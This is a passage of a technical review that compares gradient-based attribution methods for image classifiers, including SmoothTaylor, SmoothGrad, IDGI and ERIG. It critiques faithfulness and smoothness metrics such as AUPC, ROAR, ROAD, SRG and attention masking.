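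$$\mathrm{ST}_i(x)\to-\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial^2 \bar S_c(x)}{\partial x_i^2}$$

where $\bar S_c$ is the output score averaged over the noise. SmoothTaylor therefore measures how sharply the averaged score bends, whereas SmoothGrad measures how steeply it rises. For the levelled-off network $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$, with $\sigma=1$, SmoothTaylor gives the input an importance of 0.24, where the raw gradient gives 0. For the network $f(x)=x$ it tends to 0, although the input determines the output completely.

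With a finite number of copies $R$, the noise does not cancel exactly. In the weighted-sum case, a pixel with weight $w_i$ keeps a random remainder with standard deviation $|w_i|\sigma/\sqrt R$. AUPC and AUTVC both use absolute values, so they measure this remainder as speckle that is stronger where the slope is steeper. Doubling the number of copies reduces the standard deviation by 29%.

### Raising the noise level

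Goh and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients and SmoothTaylor on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, using two networks, DenseNet121 and ResNet152. They ran Integrated Gradients with 50 steps, using either a black baseline or an average over 1, 5, 10 or 20 random-noise baselines. They ran SmoothTaylor with 100, 150 and 200 copies and noise levels of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They scored each setting on output sensitivity (AUPC) and smoothness (AUTVC), where lower is better for both.

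SmoothTaylor mostly scored best on both smoothness and output sensitivity. Integrated Gradients improved greatly when averaged over many noise baselines instead of using a black one, but it still scored slightly worse than SmoothTaylor. It also needed more computation, since 20 baselines with 50 steps each take 1,000 gradients per picture and SmoothTaylor took at most 200. So far, the two measures improved together.

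Raising SmoothTaylor's noise level from 0.3 to 0.7 made the maps smoother (lower AUTVC) but worse on the output test (higher AUPC), for all three numbers of copies on both networks. Goh and colleagues write in their discussion of the noise level that AUTVC rises with the noise, but it falls in their table of results. The table is more plausible, because averaging over a wider neighbourhood should smooth a map.

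Using more copies, by contrast, improved SmoothTaylor's performance. Goh and colleagues report that it rose with $R$, and they credit the extra smoothing. More copies reduce speckle caused by sampling error and so give a better estimate of the same quantity, whereas a higher noise level changes the quantity being estimated. Sarpong and Commey point out that SmoothGrad's average, with signs kept, is the exact gradient of a smoothed model. A map can describe that smoothed model perfectly and still do poorly on an output test, because the test runs the original model. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* calls the resulting distortion an "explanation gap" and finds it in other smoothing methods, including Grad-CAM.

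Too little noise is also harmful. In a wider search of noise levels from 0.0001 to 2, with 100 copies, AUPC was worse below 0.001 and again at 2. Goh and colleagues attribute this to shattered gradients across the network's many linear zones. The limit above suggests a simpler reason for the lower end. When the copies are almost identical to the picture, the gradient hardly varies between them, which leaves mostly the random remainder.

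None of these results has error bars. The six comparisons also share the same 1,000 pictures, so they are much weaker evidence than six independent experiments. They agree in direction, which makes pure chance unlikely, but the averages don't show how many pictures followed the trend. Goh's 2021 slides describe the choice between 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as having "little effect".

### Tuning the noise level for each picture

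Smilkov and colleagues had noticed that the best noise level for SmoothGrad depends on the picture. Goh and colleagues found the same for SmoothTaylor and wrote a search procedure, adaptive noising, that adjusts $\sigma$ separately for each picture. It runs for at most 20 rounds with 150 copies and looks for the noise level with the lowest AUPC or the lowest AUTVC, whichever the user has chosen. On DenseNet121 the two targets gave these averages:

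| Target of the search | AUPC | AUTVC |
|---|---|---|
| AUPC | 19.55 | 1.14 |
| AUTVC | 22.14 | 0.99 |

Dividing these AUPC values by the curve's 30 steps shows that, on average, 65% of the output score remained when the search minimised AUPC and 74% when it minimised AUTVC. On ResNet152, SmoothTaylor lost its advantage on the output test when the noise level was set for smoothness alone, with an AUPC of 22.52, worse than the roughly 21 of Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline.

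The AUPC of 19.55 makes the method look better than it is, because Goh and colleagues chose the noise level using the same measure they then reported. Computing AUPC involves random draws. If 20 noise levels were equally good and their measured scores varied independently with a standard deviation of $s$, the lowest score would on average be about $1.9s$ below the true value. Neighbouring noise levels give similar maps, so the real bias is probably smaller. Integrated Gradients was not tuned this way, so comparing its AUPC with the tuned 19.55 is unfair.

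The figure of 22.14 does not have this problem, since the search for smoothness did not use AUPC. The same goes for the AUTVC of 1.14. The gap of 2.6 between the two AUPC values is therefore in the right direction but somewhat exaggerated. Tuning with one set of random draws and reporting the score from a fresh set would remove the part of the gap that comes from luck. This would take a lot of computation, as a search over 20 noise levels already takes 30,000 runs of the network per picture.

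*NoiseGrad* (2021), which adds noise to a network's weights, also chooses SmoothGrad's noise level by score. It uses 20%, which scored best in most of the paper's own experiments, so the tuning helped a rival method. It sets the noise in the weights by how far the classifier's accuracy drops, which does not require scoring any maps. Zhou, Wang and Ma (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, criticise setting SmoothGrad's noise by hand or by rule of thumb, and propose an adaptive method based on statistical confidence levels.

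### Dividing up the change in the output score

Myana and colleagues compare six attribution methods, including their own Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG). Five of them follow a path of pictures $x^{(0)},\dots,x^{(K)}$ from a baseline to the image. At every step the output score changes a little, and the method divides that change among the pixels:

$$M_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_i^{(k)}\Big[S_c\big(x^{(k)}\big)-S_c\big(x^{(k-1)}\big)\Big],\qquad \sum_i w_i^{(k)}=1$$

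Integrated Gradients weights each pixel in proportion to its gradient times the change in its value. Blur Integrated Gradients does the same along a path from a blurred picture to the sharp one, and Guided Integrated Gradients uses a path that avoids large gradients.

*IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) introduces Important Direction Gradient Integration, which divides each change in the score among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients, $w_i=g_i^2/\sum_j g_j^2$. Suppose the gradient for two pixels is (3, 1) and both pixels move by 1, so the score rises by 4. Integrated Gradients gives the pixels 3 and 1, whereas IDGI gives them 3.6 and 0.4. Yang and colleagues split the step (1, 1) into a part along the gradient, (1.2, 0.4), and a part at right angles to it, (−0.2, 0.6). The second part does not change the score, since $3\times(-0.2)+1\times0.6=0$, but in Integrated Gradients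 it shifts 0.6 of importance from the first pixel to the second. They call this shift "noise" and remove it.

The word "noise" is questionable. If the network computes $3x_1+x_2$, setting the first pixel from 1 back to zero lowers the score by exactly 3, the value Integrated Gradients assigns it. IDGI can even rank the pixels in the wrong order. If the first pixel changes by 0.1 and the second by 1, removing the first lowers the score by 0.3 and removing the second lowers it by 1, but IDGI still gives the first pixel 90% of the total. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that IDGI violates linearity, the axiom that would rule this out, and reply that real networks are not linear.

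ERIG puts the squared gradients through a softmax:

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. A low temperature gives nearly everything to the pixels with the steepest gradients, and a high one gives every pixel almost the same. Among all weights that put at least a set amount on steep gradients, these have the highest entropy. Myana and colleagues also prove a stability result. If the picture changes by a small amount $\eta$, the change in the map that comes from shifting weights is at most about

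$$\frac{L_f^2\,L_g\,|\Gamma|\,\lVert\eta\rVert}{2\tau}$$

where $L_f$ limits the network's slope, $L_g$ limits how fast the slope changes, and $|\Gamma|$ is the length of the path. The bound falls to zero as the temperature rises, but in that limit every pixel has the same importance.

### Noise and insertion on six networks

The main experiments use ImageNet pictures, three convolutional or partly convolutional networks (ResNet101, EfficientNet and MobileNetV4) and three vision transformers (ViT-Base, EVA-02 and DeiT3). The path methods took 200 steps, mostly from a black baseline, and SmoothGrad averaged 50 copies with 10% noise. These are the results for ResNet101:

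| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Overlap with object (higher is better) | LINV-C (higher is cleaner) | Histogram entropy (bits) | JPEG size ratio | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395 | 0.078 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.310 | 0.064 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.381 | 0.045 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
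| SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.129 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.021 | 9.4 | 4.5 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.162 | 16.8 | 4.2 | 0.27 | 0.75 |

SmoothGrad's maps are cleaner than those of Integrated Gradients by LINV, but they have the lowest insertion scores of the six methods and worse deletion scores than Integrated Gradients. This holds on all six networks, so smoothing at first appears to damage the maps.

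The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing, because SmoothGrad averages raw gradients while Integrated Gradients adds up contributions along a path. Yang and colleagues tested the unsmoothed gradient on eleven networks, and it also had lower insertion scores than every path method, so smoothing may not explain SmoothGrad's lower scores. A fair test of smoothing would compare Integrated Gradients with a SmoothGrad average of Integrated Gradients. Myana and colleagues made such maps, but report only their stability and noise.

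It is also unclear whether SmoothGrad's maps are smoother. They have the largest JPEG files on all six networks and the highest histogram entropy, which suggests more fine detail or a wider spread of grey levels. LINV depends on the size of a map's values, so its scores for maps of slopes and maps of contributions, which have different units, are not directly comparable. Myana and colleagues compute the JPEG and entropy figures after converting each map to 256 grey levels, which removes the difference in units. But as with total variation, a few extreme pixels can then hide the speckle in the rest of a map.

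The measures of concentration also disagree with each other. ERIG has the lowest entropy of pixel shares on every network and IDGI the second lowest, while the other four methods have entropies between 0.996 and 0.999 of the maximum. IDGI ranks first on five networks by the Gini index, and ERIG ranks in the middle. Myana and colleagues explain that IDGI's maps have a few pixels with very high values, which raise the Gini index, while ERIG's maps have no such pixels but have a less noisy background.

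Myana and colleagues do not correlate these measures with insertion scores, but their tables contain the data to do so. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between LINV-C and insertion is 0.14 on ResNet101 and 0.43 to 0.60 on the other networks. For JPEG compression, with smaller files ranked higher, it is 0.77 to 0.94. So the maps that compressed well also did well on insertion, while LINV predicted insertion scores poorly. But six methods is a small sample, and much of the pattern comes from IDGI and ERIG, which both use squared gradients. These correlations therefore do not show that making a map more compressible would raise its insertion score.

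Another output test in the same study favours SmoothGrad. It uses FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial pictures of birds assembled from separate parts. The tester removes one part at a time and checks whether parts with higher total importance cause larger falls in the output score. On the transformer, the rank correlation was 0.56 for SmoothGrad and 0.30 for Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad came first on two of the three networks and scored below Integrated Gradients on the third, ResNet-50. A method can rank parts best even if it ranks pixels worst, because adding up importance over a whole beak or wing averages out speckle, and removing a whole part is a larger change than revealing scattered pixels.

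### IDGI's two results on localisation

IDGI ranks first or second on insertion on five of the six networks and third on MobileNetV4, but it has the lowest overlap with the outlined object on all six. Myana and colleagues conclude that IDGI assigns importance to a few irregular gradient spikes rather than to the object. By contrast, Yang and colleagues had found that IDGI improved localisation for all three path methods on all eleven networks they tested.

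The two teams measured localisation differently. Myana and colleagues scaled each map to run from 0 to 1, marked the pixels above a threshold, computed the overlap between the marked area and the object, and averaged the result over 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. This measure can give a low score to a map that separates the object from the background perfectly. For example, an object might have 1,000 pixels, one with an importance of 100 and the rest with 1, on a background of zeros. After scaling, 999 of the object's pixels have a value of 0.01, which is below the lowest threshold, so the marked area is a single pixel and the overlap is 0.001.

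Yang and colleagues used measures that a spike does not affect in this way. One is the chance that a random pixel of the object ranks above a random pixel of the background. Adding IDGI to Integrated Gradients raised this chance from 0.71 to 0.81 on their version of ResNet101. Another measure uses the best threshold for each map. The imaginary map would get a perfect score on both. IDGI's last place on overlap is therefore evidence that its maps are spiky, but it gives little information about where the important pixels are.

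Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, repeated the experiments on ten networks and mostly confirmed IDGI's insertion results. IDGI improved Integrated Gradients and Guided Integrated Gradients on all ten, but slightly lowered the insertion score of Blur Integrated Gradients on three. Scores also depended more on the number of steps with IDGI. Going from 32 to 128 steps on InceptionV3 raised the insertion score of Integrated Gradients from 0.129 to 0.135 without IDGI, and from 0.382 to 0.419 with it.

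Absolute scores were far less reproducible than the direction of the improvement. On DenseNet121, Yang and colleagues reported an insertion score of 0.293 for Integrated Gradients, while Singhi and Kumari reported 0.127. That gap is larger than many reported improvements of one method over another. The two groups used different software, pre-trained weights and numbers of steps.

### How much of ERIG's lead is a matter of scale

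ERIG's insertion, deletion and related scores are on average 0.44% better than those of the next best method, practically a tie. Its large advantages are in noise and stability. On ResNet101, its LINV-C is 7.4 points above IDGI's, but dividing every value in IDGI's map by about 4,900 would close that gap without changing how the map looks.

Myana and colleagues support LINV by showing that it correlates with two measures of stability, max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz measure. The rank correlation is 0.91 to 0.93 over all 36 combinations of method and network. Neither stability measure adjusts for the size of the map in their version, so shrinking a map improves all three scores. The two stability measures are also almost proportional to each other here, because a random alteration of 150,528 colour values nearly always has the same overall size. On ResNet101, max-sensitivity is about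 22.4 times the local Lipschitz measure for every method.

Relative input stability does adjust for scale, by dividing the change in the map by the size of the map. Its correlation with LINV is only 0.52 to 0.55, and 0.17 to 0.23 without ERIG. Myana and colleagues give the adjustment for scale as the likely reason. It also shrinks ERIG's lead over the next-best method:

| Network | Lead on max-sensitivity | Lead on relative input stability |
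|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 116 times | 11.7 times |
| EfficientNet | 60 times | 5.0 times |
| MobileNetV4 | 51 times | 4.5 times |
| ViT-Base | 31 times | 1.4 times |
| EVA-02 | 79 times | 7.3 times |
| DeiT3 | 200 times | 12.7 times |

The lead disappeared in two other experiments. For a vision transformer trained on pet photographs, ERIG had the best max-sensitivity of the six methods but the worst relative input stability. The same happened for ViT-Base on ImageNet pictures when Myana and colleagues combined every path method with SmoothGrad.

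The softmax explains why ERIG's values vary so little. When $g_i^2/\tau$ is small, as it is for nearly all pixels of a large picture at $\tau=3$, the weights are close to

$$w_i\approx\frac1N\left(1+\frac{g_i^2-\overline{g^2}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of input values and $\overline{g^2}$ the average squared gradient. Every pixel receives an even share, $1/N$, plus or minus a small correction. If the output score rises by 1 along the path, the even share on ResNet101 is 6.6 millionths. A LINV-C of 16.8 corresponds to noise of about 4 billionths, over 1,500 times smaller. The map is almost flat, and only rescaling makes its pattern visible.

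A variant of ERIG supports this reading. Myana and colleagues multiplied each weight by the sign of its gradient. For a nearly flat map, this should produce differences about as large as the even share, and on ResNet101 the noise rose to about 3 millionths. The variant overlapped the object better on all six networks but scored worse on insertion, deletion, stability and noise.

In the approximation, raising the temperature tenfold makes the corrections ten times smaller, raises LINV by 2 points and leaves the order of the pixels unchanged. Myana and colleagues also found that LINV rises steadily with temperature. But their fidelity scores fell at very high temperatures, which the approximation does not predict, though differences that small may be lost to rounding.

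Even relative input stability may overstate how stable ERIG is. The metric's denominator is the size of the whole map, and in a nearly flat map most of that size comes from the equal amount that every pixel receives. Adding a constant to any map would enlarge the denominator in the same way and make the map seem more stable.

Scale cannot explain all of ERIG's advantage over IDGI, because the overlap scores come from rescaled maps and ERIG still leads by 0.162 to 0.021 on ResNet101. One real difference is that IDGI divides up the full change in score at every step, even where all the gradients are tiny and mostly irregular. ERIG spreads the change at those steps almost evenly, so its pattern comes mainly from the steps where gradients are large. This could make its maps less spiky, and a less spiky map also overlaps better when the thresholds are fixed.

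### Measures or tuning

When two formulas rank the same finished maps differently, the difference comes from the measures. This explains why SmoothGrad is cleaner than Integrated Gradients by LINV but more detailed by JPEG, why IDGI's localisation results contradict each other, and why ERIG falls from first to last on stability for two transformers.

Tuning affects the size of some of the leads. Myana and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1,000 and chose 3 as the best compromise between the same kinds of score they report, but they ran SmoothGrad at its recommended setting. ERIG's lead in localisation also held on the pet photographs, so it is not limited to the ImageNet pictures. In Goh's study, choosing the noise level by AUPC made the best AUPC look better than it should.

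Neither explanation accounts for the rise in AUPC between noise levels of 0.3 and 0.7. Goh and colleagues fixed those levels in advance for all pictures and changed only the amount of noise. The rise is the best evidence in either study that smoothing beyond a certain point reduces output sensitivity, but it comes from one method on two networks.

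## Whether replacing pixels distorts output tests

Output tests replace pixels with something else, often black patches or squares of random noise, which are absent from the ordinary photographs used to train the network. The output score may therefore fall because the replacement pixels are unfamiliar rather than because the original pixels contained evidence for the prediction.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% on intact pictures to 0.5% on the altered ones. A network trained from scratch on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the first network could not use it.

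The damage from replacing pixels probably depends on the shape of the marked region, so it could change how methods rank. A solid square of 22 by 22 pixels has 88 borders between altered and intact pixels, while the same 484 pixels scattered singly have 1,936. With black fill, nearly all of these borders become sharp artificial edges. A speckled map could therefore lower the output score faster than a smooth one, even if the pixels it marks are no better as evidence. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) treats isolated pixels as a separate cause of the drop in score, in addition to the loss of the information they carried.

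Gentler fills do not always prevent distortion. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports an output test that uses simple inpainting, which estimates removed pixels from their surroundings. Integrated Gradients made the output fall by far the fastest at first, but then the curve levelled off. The review links the early fall to adversarial examples, which fool the network while most of the evidence remains.

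### Retraining on the altered pictures

Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to separate the effect of distorting a picture from the effect of removing information. The tester computes a map for every training and test picture, replaces the 10% of pixels rated most important with the mean colour, and trains a new network on the altered pictures, then repeats the process for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If the map is good, the new network's accuracy falls sharply.

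Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset to show the benefit of retraining. Only four of its 16 inputs were informative, and they removed the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, as if the order were good. With retraining, accuracy held until those 12 were gone, as it should.

On three collections of photographs, raw gradients, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and ordinary SmoothGrad all did worse than a random order of pixels. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps. Both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the picture.

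ROAR's main weakness is that it tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose the original network recognised dogs by their ears, and a map correctly marks the ears. The new network can learn to use noses instead, so its accuracy stays high and the map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy problem and test several removal levels to detect it. But they also got 63.53% accuracy from a random tenth of the pixels, which shows how redundant photographs are. A map that does worse than random on ROAR may still describe the original network correctly.

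ROAR is also expensive. The full study used 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each.

### Holes that reveal the class

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the holes. If a map outlines a bird, blanking out the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on black-and-white masks that showed only the holes. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

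They describe the effect in terms of mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ tells you about $B$. If $x'$ is the altered picture, $C$ the class and $M$ the mask, then

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x')$$

ROAR's accuracy depends on the left-hand side. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which the tester wants to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third would cancel the second if the holes could not be located from the altered picture. With a constant fill colour the holes are easy to find, so the third term is close to zero and does not offset the second.

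Their remedy, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the holes hard to see. It estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If some neighbours are missing too, a computer solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to detect the formula.

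Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most relevant pixels first, and again by removing the least relevant first. The rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01 with a constant fill and retraining, and 0.61 with the neighbour fill. The neighbour fill also made retraining nearly unnecessary, since the rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

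Some disagreement remained. Guided Backpropagation, for instance, did badly in both orders, although a map can be bad in one respect but not the other. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that ROAD does not carry over to other kinds of data because its neighbour fill relies on properties of images.

### A bias towards solid regions

Filling from neighbours also changes which maps score well. In a smooth patch of sky, an isolated missing pixel gets back almost exactly its old value, so removing it has almost no effect. Neighbour fill can therefore hide the effect of a speckled map, while black fill can exaggerate it. In the middle of a large hole, neighbour fill produces a blur without the original detail.

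Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that both ROAR and ROAD favour solid regions. They removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same area, so neither choice used information about any network. On the CUB200 bird photographs, removing half the picture as single pixels left accuracy under ROAR at 71%, while removing a rectangle left it at 28%. ROAR would therefore rate the rectangle as a far better explanation.

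They then blurred finished maps from several attribution methods and compared the scores before and after. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. A blur adds no information about the network, but it could improve a map's ranking of pixels by averaging out errors, so these counts alone do not prove the scores are wrong. The random rectangles are clearer evidence of bias because there was nothing to improve.

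An earlier result supports this. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) introduced an attribution method that did slightly worse on ROAR than Grad-CAM. Smoothing its maps made it perform as well as Grad-CAM.

Song and colleagues also measured the total variation of the maps. Before any blurring, a linear fit on total variation explained 82% to 95% of the differences in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. A high ROAR score is therefore not independent support for a smooth map. They recommend reporting total variation next to ROAR scores so readers can see how much of a method's lead could come from this bias.

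### Separating the fill from the order

*Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* found that even fills chosen to be neutral affect the scores. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) looked for a measure that would depend less on the fill. They built 40 versions of the output test from five replacement rules, four region sizes and two networks. Across these versions, removing the most relevant regions first produced 17 different rankings of the same methods, and removing the least relevant first produced 23. A researcher could therefore often make a preferred method rank first by choosing which version to use.

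To compare the versions, they replaced regions in random order and measured the area $R$ under the resulting curve. They call a replacement rule reliable if $R$ is high, which means the network still recognises the picture after random replacements.

How natural a fill looks to a person is a poor guide to how well it performs by this standard. Pieces of other photographs look natural, but they lowered the output score quickly, apparently because they conflicted with the rest of the picture. Patches of mean colour look artificial, but they hardly changed the output of one of the two ResNet-50 networks. That network's training had included heavily altered pictures, and it had learned to ignore blank patches. A diffusion model, which fills the gap with plausible generated content, produced the most reliable fill.

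The value of $R$ also limits what each order of removal can show. If the score collapses after a few random replacements, a good map has little room to make it collapse faster. If the score hardly moves, a good map has little room to preserve it better. Blücher and colleagues therefore combine the two orders in the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), where $A$ is the area under each curve:

$$\mathrm{SRG}=\underbrace{(R-A_{\text{most first}})}_{\text{gain over random}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{least first}}-R)}_{\text{gain over random}}=A_{\text{least first}}-A_{\text{most first}}$$

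Subtracting one order's score from the other's cancels the random baseline, along with any damage that every replacement does equally. In the toy network from the discussion of AOPC, a map that ranked its regions correctly had an average fall of 0.56 in one order and 0.24 in the other, a gap of 0.32. If every replacement also did 0.02 of damage, whichever region it hit, the falls would become 0.60 and 0.28, but the gap would still be 0.32. Samek and colleagues had already computed this gap, but Blücher and colleagues note that later work did not take it up.

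With SRG, the 40 versions gave only seven rankings, which differed mainly in the order of weak methods. The final benchmark used 25 large regions per picture and an inpainting fill. It also contains a comparison missing from the work of Myana and colleagues, namely Integrated Gradients with and without SmoothGrad:

| Method | SRG alone (higher is better) | SRG with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.25 | 0.30 |
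| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Smoothing improved the gradient's score but halved that of Integrated Gradients. Rong and colleagues had found the opposite for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, where the smoothed version ranked first of four variants in both orders of removal. They removed single pixels from tiny images, whereas Blücher and colleagues averaged each map over large regions. That averaging already removes speckle, which may explain why smoothing didn't help Integrated Gradients, but not why it lowered the score.

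Agreement between versions also does not prove that they are right, because 40 versions can share a bias. A high $R$ does not guarantee a good test either. The test would measure nothing if a fill restored every missing pixel perfectly, yet that fill would have the highest possible $R$.

### Training on random holes

ROAR trains the network on images with pixels removed according to the saliency map, so the holes can reveal the class. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) instead fine-tunes the already trained network on images with random holes. These holes don't depend on any map, so one run serves all attribution methods.

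The test then removes only a random part of the region that a map marks, and never more than the share of the picture that was missing in training. For example, if that share was 10% and the tester wants to remove half of the 400 pixels marked in a 1,000-pixel picture, the test removes 100 pixels instead of 200. The map's score is the resulting fall in accuracy.

To check the method, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to a map and assumed that noisier versions were worse. The table shows how each test's ranking correlated with this assumed order when the tester removed important pixels. A correlation of −1 means the ranking matched the order, and 1 means it was exactly reversed.

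| Pictures and starting map | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial random removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Partial removal without fine-tuning, shown in the third column, already gave a perfect ranking in three of the four cases. Fine-tuning made a difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where F-Fidelity's ranking still contained mistakes. ROAR ranked those maps in almost exactly the reverse order and favoured the noisiest. ROAR's bias towards smooth maps is therefore not universal, and information leaking through the holes can apparently outweigh it.

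This check cannot show whether smooth maps are better, because adding noise makes a map both less accurate and less smooth. Total variation would probably also rank these maps perfectly, without access to the network.

F-Fidelity shares one weakness with ROAR, since the fine-tuned network differs slightly from the one that produced the maps. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this by fine-tuning a language model on text with missing words first, then using that same model for prediction, explanation and testing. The fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on any of 16 datasets. But it has to be done before a model is deployed, so it doesn't help with a network that is already in use.

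### Small adversarial changes instead of holes

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (*International Journal of Computer Vision*), avoid making holes in the picture. They change every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction makes the network less confident of the class. They then undo the change pixel by pixel, starting with the pixels a map ranks highest. If the map is good, the network's confidence should recover quickly. Because $\varepsilon$ is small, the picture looks almost normal throughout.

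They tested 16 attribution methods on 15 combinations of dataset and network. Their measure ranked the methods more consistently than deletion and insertion did, and it was the only one to pass all their checks with deliberately uninformative maps. SmoothGrad came first, although Hooker and colleagues had found it worse than a random order.

The two results can both be right because the tests ask different questions. When $\varepsilon$ is very small, undoing the change at pixel $i$ raises the output score by about

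$$\varepsilon\left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The best possible map for the adversarial test is the absolute value of the gradient, so the test suits gradient-based methods, much as infidelity does when the changes are tiny. Adversarial test scores may be a poor guide to what happens when a whole region is removed.

These pictures are also probably unfamiliar to the network. Their pixel values are close to those of real photographs, but an adversarial change works because it produces a response in the network that ordinary pictures do not.

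### Removing patches inside a transformer

Vision transformers allow a tester to remove part of a picture without replacing it. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers. In every layer, each patch gathers information from the others. Patch $i$ gives patch $j$ the weight

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k\exp(s_{ik})}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is a relevance score that the network computes. Attention masking sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity for every removed patch $j$. Its weight becomes zero and the other weights grow to fill the gap. If three patches have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first leaves 0.6 and 0.4 for the others. No colour has to stand in for the missing patch, because nothing in the calculation uses it.

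A convolutional network cannot remove patches internally, since its filters need a number at every pixel. Blücher and colleagues found that filling holes with a diffusion model affected a transformer in nearly the same way as removing patches internally, even in its hidden layers. This agreement supports both methods because they work so differently.

Attention masking avoids artificial content, but a half-empty picture may still be out of distribution for a transformer trained only on complete ones. Masking also works only on whole patches, so it cannot test the fine detail in a map.

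### Four replacement rules on breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared attention masking with three fills on breast MRI scans. Their transformer classified each scan as no lesion, benign or malignant. The public dataset has 1,022 scans, each of one breast, and they kept 116 for testing.

Poolpol and colleagues studied seven attribution methods. Two use only the transformer's attention weights and give the same map for every class. The other five, one of them in two versions, produce a separate map for each class. These include Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which uses gradients to weight the attention in each layer and then combines the layers. The researchers ran the deletion test on these five methods with every replacement rule. "Black" and "white" are values outside the range found in any test scan, and "minimum" is the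 darkest value in the scan itself.

| Method | Black | Minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| GMAR (first version) | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

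Lower scores are better. With black fill, Grad-CAM beat a random order by only 0.008, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beat random by 0.176. The scores are averages over the three classes, so a network that ignored the scan would score one third. A random order scored 0.355 with black fill, so the output must have collapsed after the first few replacements, leaving almost no room for a good map to do better. A low $R$ describes this situation.

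The order of the top two methods changed with the replacement rule. Gradient Attention Rollout was ahead with black fill, Grad-CAM was ahead with the minimum and white fills, and the two tied under attention masking. But their scores never differed by more than 0.010, and their 95% confidence intervals overlapped under every rule, so the changes in order could be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that the replacement rule determines how well the test distinguishes a good map from a random one.

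The order of the top two methods also depended on the test. With attention masking, Grad-CAM did better on insertion (0.637 against 0.621), while Gradient Attention Rollout did better on deletion over the first 30% of patches (0.110 against 0.117).

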